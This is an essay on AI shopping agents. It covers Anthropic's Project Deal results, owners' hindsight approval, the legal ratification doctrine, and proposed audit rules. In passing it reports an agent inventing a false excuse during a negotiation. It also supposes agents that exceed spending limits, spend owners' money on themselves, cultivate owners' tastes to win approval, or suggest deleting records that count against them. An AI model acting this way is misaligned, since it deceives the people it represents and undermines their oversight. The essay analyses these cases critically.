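Four markets ran at once, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The researchers assigned models at random separately for each mixed market, so some people had Opus in one and Haiku in the other, with the same goods and instructions.

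Only one market's deals were carried out, and participants did not learn which market it was until they had completed a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners then met to exchange the goods. No agent in that market ran on Haiku, so the losses from having the weaker model were all in deals that nobody carried out.

### What the weaker model cost

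One owner's agent sold her broken folding bicycle for $65 when it ran on Opus and for $38 when it ran on Haiku, to the same buyer. An Opus agent started the price of a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked for $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

The averages show the same pattern. The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku, and a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

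| Measure | Difference with Opus | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price differences are about a fifth of the $12 median price and closer to an eighth of the $20.05 average price. The average may be the fairer comparison because a few expensive items can account for much of an average difference. The typical owner took part in between five and six deals in each market, so the weaker model cost her roughly $14, not counting the deals it failed to make.

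The draw determined which model each person had, but not which deals took place. As Anthropic points out, Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities, in which case these figures overstate their advantage in haggling.

Having Opus as an agent seems to have given buyers some protection against sellers with a strong agent. The blogger dgallitelli, who read the study's technical appendix, gives the average price for each pairing of models. When the buyer's agent ran on Haiku, Opus sellers got $24.18 and Haiku sellers $19.69. When it ran on Opus, they got almost the same, $18.63 and $18.84. These are raw averages over different goods, so they are weaker evidence than comparisons of the same item.

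### What the owners noticed

Owners rated the fairness of individual deals from 1, unfair to one side, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. An average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions and cancelled each other out. Owners with Opus agents were slightly more satisfied, but the difference was not significant.

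The survey also asked people to rank their results in the four markets from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result. If the model made no difference to the rankings, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345).

The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker agents had no idea they were losing out. The data don't establish this, and owners may well have noticed something. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus result for the majority to be significant. Even if 70% of all such owners preferred it, a group of 28 would reach that threshold only about half the time. The satisfaction estimate is also imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a quarter of a point in Haiku's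 favour to 0.7 points in Opus's.

Still, the owners' approval was a poor guide to which model had represented them. A guess that each of the 28 owners had Opus in the market she ranked higher would have been right 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The price estimates were clearer partly because they drew on 782 deals, while each owner had only a handful to judge by.

The owners probably also judged their agents leniently. They were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they traded mostly cheap things with colleagues for one week. A person selling a car would presumably look up what similar cars sell for, and over a year of trading, owners might learn to judge their agents better. Of the 69 owners, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. According to dgallitelli, Anthropic did not register its analysis plan in advance and has not released the data.

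The owners also answered before exchanging the goods. They knew the items and prices but had not yet used what they bought, so their answers were closer to immediate approval than to hindsight approval.

### A good deal and the best available deal

More hindsight might not have helped much with the prices. Suppose Dana would sell her old bicycle for anything above $30. If her agent gets $38, she is $8 better off, and if it gets $65, she is $35 better off. Asked about either sale by itself, she will approve, and rightly, because it was better than no sale. But how well her agent bargained depends on the most the buyer would have paid, which Dana still won't know even months later.

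The buyer has the same difficulty. After riding the bike all summer, he will know a lot about its brakes, but not whether the seller would have taken $20 less.

Approval can fail as a test even without manipulation. The agents in Project Deal did not consult their owners during the trading, and Anthropic reports no case of an agent trying to improve its owner's opinion of a deal. An owner could be content with a poor price without any effort by her agent, because she did not know what better deal it could have made. The dishwasher buyer in the RLHS study lacked the same kind of information.

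dgallitelli attributes owners' failure to notice to their never observing the negotiations. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the four markets were open for participants to read on Slack, including one of the mixed ones. Reading along might have exposed an obvious blunder. But a transcript of the $38 sale shows an agent and a buyer agreeing on $38, and a seller who reads it has no particular reason to think of $65.

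### Why seeing all four results did not settle it

Participants could compare their results when they ranked them, because the researchers had shown them what they bought and sold in all four markets. If only the bicycle's price had changed between markets, its seller would almost certainly have noticed.

But the goods also differed between markets. Only 161 of the 575 items on offer sold in more than one market, so an owner might have had to weigh a bicycle and a plush dog against a painting and some extra money. With about $14 at stake on prices, an owner could reasonably choose the bundle with nicer things. Luck also played a part, since two agents running on the same model could come back with different bundles, and each owner saw only one result from each mixed market.

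Owners could also benefit when another owner's agent was weak. The man who bought the bicycle, for example, had good reason to prefer the market in which its seller got only $38.

Some participants cared about things other than price. One asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and got one that wiped away a tear while haggling over the bicycle. Another wanted his agent to be nice because he would be trading with his coworkers. If it sold something for a few dollars less, it may have been doing what he asked.

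The 11 people who preferred their Haiku result may therefore have been right about what suited them. Anthropic describes the Opus results as objectively better, but it mainly measured prices and the number of deals, and an extra deal is an improvement only if the owner wants what they get from it. There is fairly good evidence that owners' approval did not reflect the difference in prices. But the experiment had no independent measure of how much each owner wanted each item, so it does not show whether those 11 misjudged their own interests.

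Owners could also misjudge how much their instructions affected the outcome. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and about 41% of participants asked for aggressive bargaining, by dgallitelli's account. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Aggressive sellers got roughly $6 more for the items they sold, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjustment for this, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not significant. An owner who had asked for tough bargaining and then saw a decent price could easily have credited the instruction.

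### A second snowboard and nineteen ping-pong balls

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. He had mentioned an interest in skiing only in passing, according to an Anthropic post reproduced in ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*. The agent did rather well given what he had told it, and Anthropic found it uncanny how accurately it had modelled his taste. But he had almost no use for a second identical board. He might keep it for the story, though he would probably say no if asked whether his agent should buy this sort of thing again.

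Hindsight approval is a good test of the snowboard purchase because the owner knows he already had a snowboard. The bicycle's seller, by contrast, could learn about the $65 only from somebody else.

Another participant, Mikaela, told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. It chose a bag of 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The deals in this market were real, so the seller brought the balls in, and the office keeps them on Claude's behalf. The purchase followed her instruction. Whether she approves of it may depend on how the question is worded, since she could be delighted by the joke and still say the balls are of no use to her.

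Suppose she had never given permission and the agent had still spent $3 of her money on a present for itself. She might have found it just as funny and approved just as warmly. Her approval would then hide the fact that the agent was spending her money on itself, which a check against her instructions would catch. At $3 this hardly matters, but her approval would also teach the agent, or the company that trains it, that owners like such purchases.

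An owner can also approve of a result without considering how her agent got it. In one negotiation, two agents arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog. One of the agents apologised for a slow reply and blamed it on moving into a new place, a detail it had made up. The outing took place, and an owner who judged only by that would not object to the false excuse her agent had given in her name.

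### Checks that do not ask for approval

A follow-up experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested how well agents understood their owners without asking the owners to rate a purchase. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books by interest, and the agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after such a short conversation, though guessing would score 50%. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners, and less because they traded badly.

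Dana could do something similar by ranking ten pairs of shoes before her agent buys any. If the agent expected her to put the $180 pair first and she put it sixth, the company would know, before the agent had a purchase to defend, that it had misread her. But she would be ranking shoes she hadn't worn, and the test would only work if the agent hadn't spent the previous month telling her about racing shoes.

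A ranking of shoes would not reveal a poor price, because that requires knowing what else was on offer. In a shop with posted prices, someone could simply show Dana the $110 pair. Where agents haggle, there may be no posted price to look up. The company could instead have a second model negotiate a sample of the same purchases, as Anthropic did in its parallel markets, and show Dana both results.

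## How the law treats a purchase approved afterwards

So far Dana's verdict in June has served only as evidence about her agent. In law, approval can also change who owes what to whom. Under the doctrine of ratification, when an agent makes a deal without permission and the principal (the legal term for the owner) later adopts it, courts treat the deal as if she had authorised it from the start. Philosophers still argue about whether later consent can authorise an earlier act, but courts have long given it that effect because doing so is useful.

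American judges often take the rules on later approval from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that does not have the force of a statute. DeMott, who led its drafting, describes the rules in *Ratification* as a compromise between binding the principal only to deals she really consents to and protecting the seller from harm caused by her late decision.

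### Whether there is anything to ratify

Suppose for now that Dana's agent is a person, Leo, whom she pays to shop for her. Ratification matters only if Leo went beyond his authority, and perhaps he didn't. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed to him that she wants him to act that way. Dana's instructions, "decent running shoes" and "don't overspend", could well cover a $180 pair. A court would look at what Leo could reasonably have understood in March, so Dana's annoyance in June wouldn't affect whether he had authority.

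Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Dana mentions in April that she has lost her job, Leo can't rely on her March instruction to buy another expensive pair.

Suppose Dana had also told Leo never to spend more than $150 on shoes. The $180 purchase would then be unauthorised. The shop may still be able to hold her to the sale if something she did led it to reasonably believe that Leo could buy at that price. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Where it applies, ratification matters mostly between Dana and Leo.

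### The conditions for ratification

Under Section 4.01, Dana can ratify the purchase by expressing her assent or by acting in a way that justifies a reasonable assumption that she consents, such as wearing the shoes to work. In the United States, England and France, she does not have to tell the shop or Leo. German law requires her to tell one of them, and Dutch law requires her to tell the shop.

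Keeping the benefits of a deal counts as approval only if the person knows where they came from. In *Botticello v. Stefanovicz*, as summarised by Casebriefs, a man leased out a farm with an option to buy, although he owned only half of it. His wife received proceeds from the agreement without knowing about the option, and the court held that she had not ratified the agreement.

Under section 4.06, no ratification binds a person who was unaware that she lacked knowledge of material facts. If Dana knows that she hasn't read the details and approves anyway, her approval can bind her despite what she didn't know. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* is stricter and requires a conscious decision made with full knowledge of all relevant events.

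DeMott adds that the approval must be specific. In one case she describes, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by accepting the fund's payment. The court declined to assume this, since nothing the client signed indicated that accepting the payment would ratify the settlement. Clicking a button marked "approve all my purchases this year" might not ratify those purchases, for a similar reason.

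Section 4.05 protects the seller by limiting when Dana can approve the purchase. Her approval comes too late if the shop has already said it is pulling out, if circumstances have changed so much that holding the shop to the deal would be unfair, or if a deadline has already fixed somebody's rights. DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option. Dana could watch shoe prices for three months and adopt the purchase only if it still looked like a bargain. Hindsight makes her verdict informative about the shoes, but it also gives her an advantage over the shop.

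Under section 4.07, she must ratify the whole transaction or none of it, so she can't keep the shoes and reject the shop's no-refunds term. Ratifying also makes her responsible for how Leo got the deal. If he got a discount by falsely telling the shop that she was a student, she could be liable for the lie.

The remaining conditions rarely matter for a purchase of shoes. Leo must have acted, or claimed to act, on Dana's behalf (section 4.03), and she must have legal capacity when she approves (section 4.04). If she tells the shop she has accepted the purchase and the shop relies on this to its detriment, a court may stop her from denying that she ratified it (section 4.08).

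### What approval does for the agent

Ratification usually frees the agent from liability as well as completing the sale. Dana gives up her claim against Leo for breaking the $150 limit, and he is again entitled to his commission. The California Supreme Court applied this rule even to forgery, holding that a woman could no longer recover damages from the forger once she had ratified the forgeries. An agent who has exceeded their authority therefore has a strong reason to seek approval.

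Under Section 4.02, someone who brings about a ratification by misrepresentation, or by other conduct that would make a contract voidable, can't benefit from it. An agent also can't use the ratification as a defence if the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. In DeMott's example, an agent lends out the principal's money without authority, and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal ratifies the loan by filing a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what she can, but the agent remains liable to her.

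This second exception distinguishes wanting to keep the shoes from accepting Leo's decision to buy them. Some legal systems, including those of France and Belgium, let Dana make this distinction herself by ratifying the purchase while expressly reserving her claims against Leo.

### Four versions of Dana's approval

**Full disclosure.** Leo tells Dana that he exceeded her limit, how much he paid, and that a $110 pair would have been good enough. She replies that she'll keep the more expensive pair. She has ratified the purchase, so she owes the shop its price and has no complaint against Leo for exceeding the limit. If she regrets this in September, she can lower the limit for future purchases.

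If Leo tells Dana that no cheaper pair would have fitted her, he has misrepresented the facts and can't rely on her approval. If he just doesn't mention the cheaper $110 pair, her position is weaker. Section 4.06 concerns facts involved in the original act, and a court might decide that the availability of another pair isn't one of them, since Dana knew what Leo bought and what it cost.

She has a better argument if Leo had a stake in the sale, such as a secret commission from the shoe brand. Under section 8.06, her consent excuses that disloyalty only if Leo acted in good faith, dealt fairly with her and disclosed every material fact that he should have known would reasonably affect her judgement. The existence of a suitable pair for $70 less is surely such a fact.

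Leo discloses everything, but Dana says nothing before the shop's 30-day return period ends. DeMott holds that silence alone isn't consent, even from a principal who knows all the facts. It can become consent depending on the context. If Dana has let five earlier purchases over the limit stand, the shop may reasonably take her silence as approval, and if she wears the shoes, she is keeping the benefit of the purchase. South African courts would still find ratification only if that were the only reasonable interpretation of her conduct.

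Legal systems have disagreed about whether silence counts as approval or refusal. In Germany, a seller can demand to know whether the principal ratifies the purchase, and two weeks without a reply count as a refusal. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a model code, treated a late reply as approval, but a later text reversed this. A company that sends owners approval requests must also decide how to count silence. If it counts unanswered requests as approvals, its approval rate will partly measure how many owners ignore the requests.

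**A flattering but true report.** Leo discloses everything in March and spends the spring sending Dana marathon plans, race reviews and sincere praise. By June she loves racing and ratifies the purchase, knowing the price, the limit and the cheaper pair. The rules about what she must know don't help her, because she has all the facts.

The nearest rule is undue influence, which can make a contract voidable. It covers unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination or has good reason to trust the persuader to look after her interests. A court might apply it to protect a frail employer whose carer wore her down over months, but it is hard to imagine a court doing so for a healthy runner who enjoyed her reading.

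Under these rules, a judge can set aside manufactured approval that rests on false facts, and often approval that rests on missing ones, but mostly not approval that rests on a changed taste. That limit is defensible, because to undo the June approval a judge would have to rule that Dana's tastes in March were her real ones, and adults acquire new tastes from salespeople, friends and magazines all the time. But software can spend all spring on every customer's reading list, which a human shopper with other clients can't do for even one person.

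### Whether software can be an agent in law

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who agree that one will act for the other. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) likewise defines it by mutual consent between persons or entities. Software is neither a person nor an organisation, and the Restatement's official comments treat a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

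If that is right, the ratification rules may not apply to an AI agent's purchases at all. In a case reported in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*, the plaintiff argued that five defendants had ratified a marketing firm's unlawful text message. The court held that a supposed principal can't ratify an act when the supposed agent wasn't actually an agent, and it applied this rule even though the firm was a legal person.

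Other scholars think agency law fits software better than the definition suggests. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for treating such programs as legal agents, partly because the concept of authority gives courts a principled way to decide which of a program's contracts should bind its user. Noam Kolt used agency law in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) to analyse problems of loyalty, discretion and hidden information, but doubted that the law's usual remedies, such as monitoring, would work on systems so fast and hard to interpret.

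If Dana's shopping program is a tool, its purchases are probably her own, just as if she had clicked the button, and the shop doesn't need her approval in June. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, supports this view by allowing two automated systems to form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. Dana's complaint would then be against the company that supplied the program, under its contract with her or under consumer law. A court might instead treat that company as her agent, since a company is a legal person. The rules on disclosure and misrepresentation could then apply to it much as they do to Leo, though the company would probably have denied being her agent in its terms of service.

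### Undoing a purchase without giving a reason

Consumer law offers a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's authority. Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, someone who buys goods online can generally withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The buyer usually pays the return postage, and the seller can reduce the refund if she used the goods more than was necessary to check them. If the seller didn't tell her about the right to withdraw, she gets up to 12 extra months.

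This right covers cases that ratification rules leave out, because nobody has to prove a lie. If Dana lived in Lyon and came to feel after a week that the agent had talked her into the shoes, she could return them for that reason alone. But the right doesn't help someone who is still persuaded. Fourteen days is also too short for Dana to learn what she would from running 300 miles in the shoes, and running even 30 miles in them could reduce her refund.

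The US model law on electronic transactions has a narrower rule that covers only errors. It applies when an individual makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system and that system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. Suppose Dana is ordering shoes on a shop's automated page, types 11 instead of 1, and gets no confirmation screen. She can avoid the order if she promptly notifies the shop when she learns of the error, takes reasonable steps to return the shoes, and has not used or benefited from them.

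That rule fits AI shopping badly. When her own agent buys the wrong pair from a shop's website, the program makes the error and no individual is dealing with the shop. Even if a court read the rule broadly enough to cover her, she would lose its protection as soon as she ran in the shoes. Under the model law, the ordinary law of mistake governs errors that the rule doesn't cover.

### Why keeping the shoes proves little

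In law, keeping a purchase doesn't always count as approving it, though a company could treat every purchase that an owner doesn't return as approved. DeMott writes only that keeping a benefit is consistent with consent, and notes that the principal may not have known what the agent did or may have had a separate right to the benefit.

A buyer's decision to keep a purchase doesn't show whether she lost by it or missed a better one. Suppose that return postage costs Dana $12 and that she would pay $25 to avoid packing and queuing. Returning the $180 shoes then gains her only $143, so she will keep any pair worth more than that to her. If this pair is worth $150 to her, she has lost $30 on it and still won't return it. The $110 pair might have been worth $145 to her, a gain of $35.

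Once the return date has passed, the buyer can no longer get a refund, so she will keep anything she considers better than nothing. The agent may also control the date. An agent that handles deliveries and returns can remind her on the second day or on the thirty-first, and that timing changes the return rate even when the shoes are the same.

A return is more informative, because it costs the owner something. Even so, she may return good shoes because she needs the money.

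### Payment records and the task the owner set

Applying any of these rules requires evidence of what Dana asked for, what the agent did and what she knew when she approved. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the customer's account, the payment service's record shows a charge, and the agent company's record shows the instruction not to buy. All three records can be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to that task.

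This happens partly because of how programs get access to accounts. A customer typically approves access once, and the program receives a digital token it can use for weeks. The retailer can't see a restriction the customer gives the agent company today, so it completes the sale if the token is valid.

Luitel proposes that the agent company turn each request into explicit limits, have the owner approve them and sign the result digitally. Every step would carry a reference number for that task, and the retailer would check the limits before taking payment. Every company would keep its own record under the same number, in a form that reveals later changes. The retailer's check would block the sale of the shirt. It would also enforce Dana's $150 limit, but the agent company would still have to turn "decent" into a rule that a shop's computer can test. Luitel would keep Dana's original words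 so that investigators could compare them with the rule.

Records from Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show which limits the user approved and what information each party received. The protocol doesn't settle who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. The US standards agency NIST published a draft concept paper on agents' identity and authority in February 2026, but it plans to start with agents working inside organisations and leave consumer shopping for later.

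Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on July 21, 2026, and it was referred the same day to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). It was still a bill when Luitel wrote about it in late August. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would require consumers' AI agents to avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, follow the user's instructions and expectations, and maintain real-time records that others can audit. The Federal Trade Commission would register the companies that provide the agents and could remove from the register those that broke the rules.

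The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, would forbid an agent to manage purchases in a way that conflicts with the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". The user could see the records on request, except for any she had told the agent to delete. That exception protects her privacy, but an agent could suggest deleting records that would count against it.

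The draft also provides that no form of user consent can waive these duties. If that covers consent given afterwards, Dana's "yes" in June would not excuse the agent for ignoring her limit in March. This would be nearly the opposite of the California ruling on forgeries, and an agent would have less to gain, at least legally, from persuading her to approve the purchase.

As introduced, the bill doesn't settle when an AI agent can bind its user or who pays when it errs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. Luitel adds that the bill would not expressly require the chain of evidence from the user's task to the final payment.

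Such records would make Dana's later approval easier to interpret. A reviewer could compare the purchase with her instruction before asking her anything, then check whether she knew about the limit and the $110 pair when she approved. If she didn't, the reviewer could tell her about both and ask again whether she approves, since disclosure changed some buyers' minds in the e-book experiment.

A change in Dana's taste would be harder to trace. The June draft requires records of actions the agent takes on the user's behalf, and sending Dana a marathon plan may not count as such an action. To see how the agent influenced her, a reviewer would also need everything it sent her between March and June. The reviewer could learn from those messages that the agent had pushed racing on her for three months, but not whether she would have taken it up anyway.
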